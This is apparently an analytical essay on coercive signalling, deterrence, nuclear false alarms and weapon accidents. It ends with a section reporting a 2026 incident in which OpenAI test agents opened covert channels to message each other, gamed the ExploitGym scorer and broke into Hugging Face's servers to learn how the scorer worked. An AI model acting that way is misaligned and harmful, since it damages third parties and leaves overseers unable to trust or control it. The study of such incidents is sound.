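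Bundy also wrote that the most urgent targets were in the South, in the minds of the Viet Cong and of their opponents in Saigon. In his covering *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he wrote that the overriding reason for reprisals was a widespread belief that Americans lacked the will to see the war through. So Washington was using the same raids to encourage Saigon, dishearten the guerrillas and coerce Hanoi. The raids might encourage Saigon without doing much to coerce Hanoi.

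### The war games of 1964

Officials had already rehearsed such a campaign in SIGMA, a series of war games run by the Pentagon's Joint Staff. Teams of officials and officers played the governments involved, and umpires judged the results of their moves. According to the archive's description of the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*, the game of 6 to 9 April 1964 had three teams of about 15 players and tested American plans for escalating the war. The online magazine War on the Rocks quotes a game director as commenting that year that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, and still keep up its pressure. South Vietnam's forces were far weaker than the American ones that later did most of the bombing. The report on the April game also warned that the strategy appeared to need strong backing from Congress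 and the public.

A second game followed in September. Participants in the series included Bundy, Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, and Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the games projected that the bombing would fail and that a long, costly war would follow, with severe political effects at home. It also credits the games with predicting when the United States would start bombing and when Marines would land at Da Nang. A press account, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, describes a secret 1964 government study that concluded escalation would neither intimidate Hanoi nor save Saigon.

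Americans played Hanoi in these games, so the results show what informed Americans expected the North Vietnamese to do rather than how the North Vietnamese would act. It is still striking that officials who tried to see the war from Hanoi's side did not find the American threat persuasive. There is little evidence that their view affected policy. The odds Bundy gave five months after the September game were wide enough to allow for almost any result.

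### How much of this was Schelling's doing?

The journalist Fred Kaplan argued in 2005 that Schelling had played a crucial part. His extract on History News Network, *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, says that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept when they looked for ways to step up the war in early 1964. The link was John McNaughton, a friend of Schelling's who was planning the campaign at the Defense Department. That May, in a memo quoted in Powerbase's *Thomas Schelling*, Bundy described the theory of the plan as "strike to hurt but not to destroy". Schelling also admired the air raids that Johnson ordered in August 1964 after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. Delmar's *The Big Fist*, a review of Schelling's book, quotes his view that the North Vietnamese and Chinese would receive this communication "with high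 fidelity".

Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked for McNaughton during the planning, doubted that the policy came from Schelling's writing. Ellsberg (1970) pointed out in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* that Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, two influential advisers, had proposed coercing Hanoi as early as 1961. He also thought the Cuban missile crisis had misled people. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs had insisted that only a large attack would work, but Kennedy had chosen a blockade, and it had succeeded. When the Chiefs again demanded all-out bombing two years later, Bundy and McNamara had reason to discount their advice. In Ellsberg's view, Schelling had put into general terms what officials around him already believed.

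The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) also argues that people exaggerate Schelling's role, but it criticizes him for assuming that both sides would understand a message sent by force in much the same way. His own chapter is more cautious. He wrote that Washington might not know exactly what it wanted from Hanoi, or how far Hanoi controlled the Viet Cong. He also recognized that it made no sense to bomb for six weeks and promise to stop once the guerrillas had been quiet for six months. Kaplan himself reports that Schelling advised ending the bombing after about three weeks.

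Ellsberg's version seems more likely, partly because he was there. But if officials arrived at the same plan by the same reasoning without Schelling's help, the plan's failure still counts against that reasoning, and Ellsberg called the campaign a fair test of it.

### What Hanoi understood

A signal of this kind has to meet five conditions. The other side must notice it, know who sent it, read it as the sender intended and believe it. The other side must also be able to give a reply that it finds tolerable and that the sender will recognise and accept.

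Hanoi could easily see that the United States was bombing it, but the finer gradations of the campaign were harder to see. Johnson approved the campaign on 13 February 1965, but political turmoil in Saigon, a diplomatic initiative and bad weather forced him to cancel the early strikes, so the first one carried out, on 2 March, was called Rolling Thunder V. It was also difficult to make a change of policy unmistakable to Hanoi while hiding it from American voters. The Pentagon Papers record a deliberate decision to move from single reprisals to sustained bombing "as gradually and imperceptibly as possible", and on 16 February Bundy admitted to Johnson that he had been confusing the president's firmness in ordering continued action with the wisdom of declaring it in public.

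The raids were even harder to read as intended because the United States never told Hanoi precisely what it wanted. Ellsberg recalled internal lists of demands that included the withdrawal of North Vietnamese personnel and an end to radio contact with the Viet Cong. Officials could not agree on how much to demand, and some did not want to commit the country to terms it might later compromise on. In public, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked Hanoi to stop what it was doing to its neighbours.

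Washington misread events too. Some Americans took the Viet Cong attack on Pleiku for a deliberate challenge because it came while Bundy was in South Vietnam and the Soviet premier was visiting Hanoi. At a 1997 conference of former enemies in Hanoi, the Vietnamese general Dang Vu Hiep said that local commanders had planned the attack without knowing about either visit.

The larger problem was that Hanoi's leaders doubted the threat because they understood American politics. Johnson had warned Hanoi in early 1964 that supporting the guerrillas was dangerous, and then campaigned for election as the candidate who would keep Americans out of an Asian war. He ordered the Tonkin raids in response to attacks on American ships, but did nothing when the Viet Cong later struck an American air base and an officers' hotel. Ellsberg thought Hanoi correctly concluded that American voters would not support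 a large war for long.

Ellsberg used a government's "critical risk" to express how believable a threat must be. It is the probability of punishment at which giving in becomes as good as resisting. If resisting is worth *R* when unpunished and *P* when punished, and the probability of punishment is *p*, then resisting is worth (1 − *p*)*R* + *pP* on average. This equals *C*, the value of giving in, when *p* = (*R* − *C*)/(*R* − *P*). The figures below are invented, with *R* set at 100 and *P* at 0.

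| Value of giving in (*C*) | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| 70 | 30 per cent |
| 10 | 90 per cent |
| −10 | 110 per cent, so no threat is enough |

Moscow in 1962 was probably closer to the first row. It could take its missiles home within weeks and survive, the United States could destroy the missiles if it refused, and Kennedy secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey. Hanoi was fighting to reunite Vietnam under its rule. Ellsberg saw essentially no chance that its leaders would make significant concessions in response to the bombing the United States carried out. If they thought giving in was worse than the bombs, a clearer message would not have helped.

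The bombing was also hard to answer because the American terms, according to the Pentagon Papers, were tantamount from Hanoi's point of view to a demand for surrender. From 13 to 18 May 1965 Johnson stopped the bombing to see whether Hanoi would reduce its attacks. Rusk explained the pause to the Soviet ambassador in Washington, and the American ambassador in Moscow tried to deliver a similar statement to his North Vietnamese counterpart, who refused to receive it. *When Narratives Clash* (Cooper 2017) repeats a Defense Department official's recollection that Rusk later compared the pause to a phone call that Hanoi had not picked up. The official noted that Rusk did not explain why the Americans had not let the phone ring longer. But Hanoi knew roughly what Washington wanted and did not want to respond.

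Vietnam is a weaker example of the misread-signal objection than its reputation suggests. *How Rolling Thunder Began* (Correll, 2015) quotes the historian Doris Kearns Goodwin, who had worked for Johnson, as saying that Johnson expected war to resemble the Senate, where everyone knew the rules and eventually reached an agreement. He was wrong about what his opponents wanted, and better signalling would not have corrected that. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, concludes that Rolling Thunder contributed little to Johnson's goal of a stable, non-communist South Vietnam.

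### How common is misreading?

Robert Jervis made the broader claim that governments misread each other. Using diplomatic history and psychological experiments, he argued, among other things, that leaders see a rival's actions as more centrally planned than they are. One example came in December 1966, when American aircraft struck near Hanoi while Polish diplomats were trying to arrange talks in Warsaw. Washington had approved the targets weeks earlier, and bad weather had delayed the raids. The Poles and the North Vietnamese took the strikes as deliberate pressure, and the talks never took place.

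Lebow and Stein studied crises in which threats had failed. In *Between Peace and War* (1981), Lebow examined 26 crises and found that leaders often challenged another state because they were in political or strategic trouble themselves, even though they had little good evidence that the other state would back down. Stein found something similar in Egypt's decision to attack Israel in 1973, when Israel was militarily superior. Later in that war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. Soviet officials afterwards told Lebow and Stein that Soviet leaders had not intended to send troops and could not understand what had prompted the alert.

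In 1989 the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal replied that such case studies could not show how well deterrence works, because a threat that succeeds may leave no crisis for historians to study. Suppose that 100 governments consider an attack, threats restrain 90 of them, and eight of the ten that attack misread the threat. Someone who studied only these ten would conclude that misreading causes wars, but whether it does depends on how many of the 90 restrained governments also misread the threat. If 72 of them did, misreading made no difference, since one in ten governments attacked whether or not they misread the threat. If only nine did, misreading was very dangerous.

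Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory predicts what states do and does not describe how leaders think, so evidence of muddled thinking does not refute it. This is a reasonable point about theories, but it is less comforting for a government relying on a particular message being understood. Amadae (2015), in *Deterrence*, quotes their view that no other theory had influenced American foreign policy nearly as much.

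Researchers disagreed just as much about how to count the successes. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which one state tried to protect another by threatening a likely attacker, and they judged that deterrence had worked in 31. Lebow and Stein rejected most of the cases, often because they saw no sign that the supposed attacker had meant to attack. Achen and Snidal seem to have been right about method, since nobody can estimate a failure rate from failures alone. But the true rate is still unknown, and the psychological evidence is still reason to expect misreadings.

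The objection that historians overlook successful threats is a stronger defense of deterrence than of compellence. A state deterred by a threat looks just like one that never intended to attack. A state that gives in to compellence usually has to do something visible, as the Soviet Union did when it shipped its missiles home from Cuba. A campaign such as Rolling Thunder is also recorded whether or not it works, so historians are less likely to overlook cases where compellence succeeded.

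### Soviet planners and limited nuclear war

American officials extended the idea of graduated harm to nuclear war. Amadae describes a directive that President Nixon signed in January 1974, which called for plans to use nuclear weapons in limited, selected strikes. The United States would spare some vital Soviet targets as hostages and pace its attacks so that Soviet leaders had time to reconsider. For this to work, officers in Moscow would have had to recognise during a nuclear war that the Americans were holding back, and understand why.

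In the early 1990s John Hines and colleagues interviewed former Soviet generals, military analysts and weapons designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study commissioned by the Pentagon. They found that Soviet planners had not shared the American idea of controlled escalation and doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. Dominic Cummings, a former chief adviser to the British prime minister, goes further in *'People, ideas, machines' II*, writing that the Soviets had planned early and heavy nuclear use in many situations and that theories such as Schelling's had been disastrously misleading.

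This criticism is too sweeping. Hines and colleagues also found that Soviet planners gave conventional war more attention over time, and that Soviet leaders dreaded using nuclear weapons. The former officers they interviewed were recalling plans from years before, and nobody knows whether their leaders would have followed those plans. The interviews do support the narrower criticism that Moscow might not have recognised a spared city as an offer to bargain.

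Cummings relies on the strategist Keith Payne, who distinguishes rational leaders from reasonable ones. A rational leader chooses means that suit his goals. Observers call him reasonable only if they also understand the goals and find them sensible. Soviet planners could be rational and still respond to a limited strike in a way Washington had not expected. The objection that strategists wrongly assume a calculating opponent would not apply to these planners, because they calculated well enough, but with different ideas about what a nuclear war would be like.

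### Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO staffs rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO did not intend the exercise as a signal to Moscow, but relations were very bad, new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany, and the exercise used some unfamiliar communications procedures. The Soviet Union put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow had warned its stations abroad of a possible attack.

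How frightened Soviet leaders were is still disputed. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Moscow had not seen a real danger of imminent war. A 1990 review for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, judging that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a hair trigger. Historians such as Vojtech Mastny and Simon Miles think later writers have exaggerated the scare. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior member of the Soviet General Staff at the time, later said he did not remember the exercise by name. There is fairly good evidence of some alarm in Soviet intelligence and parts of the armed forces, but only poor evidence that the leadership was close to ordering an attack.

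The American response may have mattered as much as the exercise. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the unusual Soviet activity and advised against raising American readiness. If he had advised raising it, Soviet officers would have had to interpret a real alert.

### When nobody is there to read the signal

NATO sent no message in 1983, but people in Moscow could believe they had received one. A reactor that is losing its coolant cannot form such a belief. Its instruments may register a temperature change caused by its operators, but the reactor does not attribute the change to anyone or wonder what they intend, and it cannot choose to comply. The same is true of a warhead with a faulty switch, or of a program that deletes the wrong files because of a coding error. The misread-signal objection does not apply in these cases, because nobody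 has misunderstood a threat or a reassurance.

Schelling recognised this limit in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, where he wrote that force works against weeds and floods, but causing pain achieves something only if the victim can feel it or has something to lose. Threatening a collision might make another driver give way, but it is useless against an unmanned vehicle. Threats may work on programs that form expectations about the people overseeing them, as theorists who model war between humans and AI systems suppose. Governments that set red lines for each other's AI projects have to meet all five conditions.

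People do misread machines. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a lamp led the operators to think that a relief valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the control system had sent the command to close. The valve was stuck open. The lamp was a signal in the engineering sense, but no one was using it to show resolve or offer a bargain, and the remedy was an instrument that showed the valve's actual position. A fault in a missile-warning system is more dangerous, because the officers watching the screen may mistake it for an enemy attack.

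## False alarms and nuclear weapon accidents

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack, but the Soviet Union had not launched anything. NORAD was the joint headquarters responsible for warning the American and Canadian governments of such an attack. In June 1980, a faulty chip again caused American screens to show missiles that did not exist. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons had also crashed in North Carolina in 1961 and in Greenland in 1968. Nobody intended these false alarms and crashes, and a better understanding of Soviet leaders would not have prevented them.

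The objection that nuclear strategists neglected accidents is based largely on cases like these. The cases also show that the danger of an accident depends partly on what the people who see it expect their enemy to do.

### A simulated attack on the live screens

During the 1979 false alarm, software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. In *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls the usual story, that a technician loaded the wrong tape, a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists repeats that story in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, where the tape is a training tape loaded by mistake. General James Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that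 his staff could not reproduce the failure and that he did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

The same attack appeared at the Pentagon and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC). Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president aboard. In a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown attributed the end of the alarm to satellites and radars that sent their data straight to SAC and the Pentagon as well as to NORAD. These sensors were working normally and had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. According to Brown, officers noticed the contradiction within a minute and dismissed the attack in less than six minutes.

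A later posting by the National Security Archive gives a less comforting account, in which the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Brown was trying to reassure a president, so his account isn't necessarily the more reliable one. Both accounts are consistent with the most important fact, that no nuclear-armed bomber took off.

The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may describe a different one. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. But Sagan writes that the November alarm began at 8:50 in the morning, Colorado time. The June 1980 alarm did come in the middle of the night. The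 National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes another night-time alarm, on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling piece of rocket for a missile and the Pentagon woke Brzezinski's assistant, William Odom. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's memory, and either man may have confused the alarms.

### A chip that turned zeros into twos

NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. At 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

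The screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles and then 200, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. Later, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Senators Hart and Goldwater's *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) explains that officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and each command post was seeing something different.

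NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received their data by another route, so NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else. Its engineers installed a program to detect the fault, then ran the system in the same configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the fault returned, the program failed to detect it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to a backup computer and removed the missile counts from the test message.

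Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly overruled the machines. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was harsher in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). It held that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis" and that both the November and June failures were preventable. GAO noted elsewhere that the Air Force had accepted a deficient computer system in September 1979, two months before the first failure. These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because the senators were asking whether anyone had nearly launched a weapon, while the auditors were asking whether NORAD should have been relying on this equipment.

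False indications were routine. In the eighteen months to the end of June 1980, officers held 147 conferences about detections of possible threats to North America, none of which was an attack. The senators noted that the sensors had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming the system, which is the trade-off in Schelling's model of surprise attack. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

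### The two bombs at Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out safety pins that only the crew was supposed to remove. One bomb then went through almost the whole sequence it would have followed over a Soviet target. Its parachute opened, its batteries came on, and when it hit the ground a switch in its nose sent the firing signal. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and blocked the detonation.

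*New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), from the National Security Archive, describes what happened to the other bomb.

| | First bomb | Second bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Parachute | Opened | Did not open |
| High-voltage battery | Came on | Did not come on |
| Arm/safe switch | Stayed at "safe" | Turned to "armed" on impact, but with broken contacts |

The crash therefore caused both failures needed for a nuclear explosion, but in different bombs. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), Parker Jones, a safety expert at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bombs' electrical systems, wrote in 1969 that three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed. In *The final switch*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) quotes an internal Sandia film in which engineers mention some thirty other incidents when a switch of this kind moved by accident.

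Sandia's original reports, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in fuller form, confirm that the switch was at "safe" and did what its designers intended. Thirty failures of such switches do not give a probability of failure, because nobody knows how many times they stayed in position in a violent accident. Still, safety in North Carolina seems to have depended on a single part with a poor record.

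The pins came out because they were connected to the cockpit by cords, so that the crew could arm the bombs quickly. Governments want weapons that always work on command and never work otherwise, but a change that helps with one goal often hurts the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the "always/never dilemma", a phrase that Sagan borrows in the passage reproduced as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

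### What RAND knew in 1958

Some people at RAND had thought about this. In October 1958 the sociologist Fred Iklé, working with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky, completed *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*. They reasoned that a clean record was little reassurance when the number of weapons and the opportunities for something to go wrong were growing so fast, because a very small risk on each occasion could add up to a serious one. They also considered the risk that someone would deliberately set off a bomb without orders, and they proposed better screening of personnel and locks on the weapons.

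Sandia's survey the following year described safety as a matter of "playing percentages", because perfectly safe weapons would not be ready for use. Military officials were more optimistic, and in 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion in the newest weapons "approaches zero".

Iklé's study remained classified for decades, so most critics could not have known about it. The study weakens the claim that strategists ignored accidents, though the best-known theories of deterrence still included little about how accidents happen.

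### Perrow's theory and Sagan's test

Perrow thought serious accidents were inevitable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little time to stop or improvise. A university is complex, but it usually has time to correct its mistakes. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can foresee how it will fail. A nuclear power station has both properties, so sooner or later several small failures will combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, not because they are frequent.

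Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, since they add parts and therefore interactions. The June 1980 alarm fits this pattern, because the false attack warning travelled in a message meant to check the lines, and the alarm recurred while engineers were looking for the fault. Duplicate checks can also make people lazy. In 2007 an Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States without knowing it because, according to The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, everyone assumed someone else would check.

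Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the American nuclear forces, which should have been a hard test because they had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. He still found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, climbing the fence, and a wrongly wired alarm in Wisconsin sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They were running a tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. In 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's screens.

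Sagan said more than Perrow about organisations' incentives not to learn. Commanders who report a near miss risk being blamed, and it is easier to blame a 46-cent chip than the design of the warning system. William Stevens, a retired Sandia official, later described similar behaviour in a history that the National Security Archive released in 2022. In 1974 Sandia warned that seven weapons carried by aircraft needed modification or retirement, but the response was mostly delay. Senior officials avoided questions about one missile warhead until Congress and the press took an interest, and in 1990 the defense secretary banned it from bombers on peacetime alert.

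### The reply from highly reliable organisations

Another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley and the psychologist Karl Weick, began by asking why some organisations that do dangerous things all day have remarkably few disasters. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and found leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training, and a habit of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency. UNIDIR's *A Limit to Safety* (2023) quotes Sagan's summary of their view, that "extremely safe operations are possible" with good design and management.

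La Porte thought Sagan had turned his and his colleagues' work into a straw man. They had described how certain organisations achieved unusual reliability, and had never claimed that accidents could not happen. Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since its supporters can count an accident as confirmation and the absence of accidents as luck. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 ended much as La Porte's research would predict, with trained people comparing independent sources and rejecting the computer's warnings.

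Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the lesson has limited use for complex, high-risk systems. A carrier's crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and finds out at once when it has done something badly. But warning officers get plenty of practice at dismissing false alarms and none at recognising a real attack.

Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. If the chance of an explosion had been 1 per cent a year, the probability of avoiding one for that long would still be about 45 per cent. The record rules out a very high risk, but it is consistent with both a safe system and a moderately dangerous one. Sagan's near misses don't settle how safe the system was, because each can count as a failure that happened or as a disaster that somebody prevented.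 The near misses do show that similar failures recurred after people had had a chance to learn from them, and on that point Sagan seems to have the stronger argument.

### The same alarm in peace and in a crisis

Whether a false alarm leads to war depends on whether anyone believes it. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of quiet periods. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

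0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.001(1 − *p*))

In ten million periods in which the chance of attack is 1 in 100,000, there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of the alarms would be real. In 10,000 periods of a crisis so severe that the chance of attack is 1 in 100, there would again be 100 attacks and 99 detections, but only about ten false alarms, so 91 per cent of the alarms would be real.

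In 1979 and 1980, officers also had other sensors, which detected nothing. The last column below covers the case in which a second system, equally accurate and entirely independent, gives no warning.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real | Chance of attack if a second system is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 9% |

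The numbers are invented, and every row assumes the same equipment. In peacetime, the decision is easy if the second system detects nothing. In a severe crisis, there is still almost a one in ten chance that the missiles are real, with perhaps a few minutes to decide. The Union of Concerned Scientists thinks that low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. Sagan points out that the same faults could have ended worse during a confrontation, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

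It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, when an attack really is more likely. The danger is greatest when leaders overestimate the threat. If they put the chance of attack at 1 in 100 and it is actually 1 in 100,000, they will treat an alarm as 91 per cent likely to be real when the right figure is 1 per cent. An exaggerated view of the enemy, such as Americans had during the missile gap, therefore makes any fault in the warning system more dangerous.

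Fear of attack also produces more accidents. SAC kept armed bombers in the air because it feared a surprise attack on their bases, and more flights meant more crashes. If tension doubles both the number of faults and the chance that somebody acts on any given fault, the risk of accidental war quadruples.

Each side also watches the other's forces, so a false alarm in one country could lead to an alert in the other. The political scientist Paul Bracken, quoted by the Council for a Livable World, described the American and Soviet warning systems as so tightly coupled that a disturbance in one part could grow throughout the whole. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to fly and respond with an alert of their own. A defense official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

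### Why the crash at Thule was more than a crash

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in a B-52 over Greenland. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles from the American air base at Thule. An *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian records that the conventional explosives in all four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered radioactive debris, but caused no nuclear explosion. One of the seven crew members died. The clean-up lasted until September and cost $9.4 million, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026), and officials estimated that it removed 90 per cent of the plutonium.

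As an accident, the Thule crash was probably further from a nuclear explosion than the Goldsboro crash. But the bomber was there to watch the base's early-warning radar, as the National Security Archive notes, and Washington kept that mission quiet. If NORAD lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or the communications link had failed.

Sagan noticed that if the burning aircraft had hit the radar station, NORAD would have lost the radar and the bomber together, just as it would in a Soviet attack. If a bomb had also produced a nuclear explosion, sensors near the base would have reported it. The last column of the table assumes that the second source is independent of the first, but at Thule one accident could have removed both. In 1959 Sandia's survey had warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced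 nuclear war". SAC ended its airborne alert flights the day after the crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*.

Even a correctly diagnosed accident has to be explained to the rival. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about the November 1979 alarm after both knew that there had been no attack. Five days after the alarm, Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable, in language that Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought gratuitously insulting. The Soviet government answered that it was not satisfied.

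None of the faults in these four cases required an opponent, so the objection about neglected accidents applies fully both here and where AI agents misbehave, as some did in 2026. Addressing it means asking who tested the system, which faults could occur together, and whether anyone has an incentive to report a near miss.

If an AI system malfunctions and damages a foreign country's computers, officials there have to decide whether another government ordered it, and they will be more likely to think so if rivalry has already led them to expect an attack. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants feared that using AI to combine early-warning data could add accidental errors, though they thought it might improve the analysis of other intelligence. One panellist defended the slowness of human communication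 in a nuclear crisis because it gives governments time for diplomacy. The June 1980 false alarm took about half an hour to resolve completely, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile.

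## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is an AI model that can run programs and work on a task for hours or days without a person directing each step. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone, and nobody there knew of the attack for about a week.

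The fullest outside account comes from two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, and one at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

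### From a test to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents. Most of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

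On 8 July some agents stuck on their tasks found an unapproved way to leave each other messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the flaw. But they expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way, so they spent most of the next few days looking for ways to fool it. Some thought that data held by Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July hundreds of agents began attacking the company, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been exchanging messages for several hours. They ran their own code on its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

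Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The journalist Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

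### The case for an accident

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which nobody had planned. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved using the intended flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any of the company's models before the attack. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one that had been solved.

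In its technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of the agents' attempts to pass the test and blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The tasks were impossible, the agents hardly ever gave up, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for doing so, and it thinks this habit carried over to tasks they were supposed to do alone. It had also unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it and got full credit.

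Each of these conditions was harmless or even useful by itself, which is how Perrow thought serious accidents begin. But the combination may not have been rare. Iklé's warning about small risks that add up applies here, because OpenAI was creating tens of thousands of occasions for it to arise. If only one agent in a thousand would think of leaving a message for the others, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent.

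There had also been warnings, and OpenAI's handling of them resembles cases Sagan studied. A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call linked it to agents taking this same test but advised that there was no need to stop them. In early July the agents' activity brought down part of OpenAI's research system, and engineers repaired it and resumed testing. The leaders who handled that outage did not know what the message board meant.

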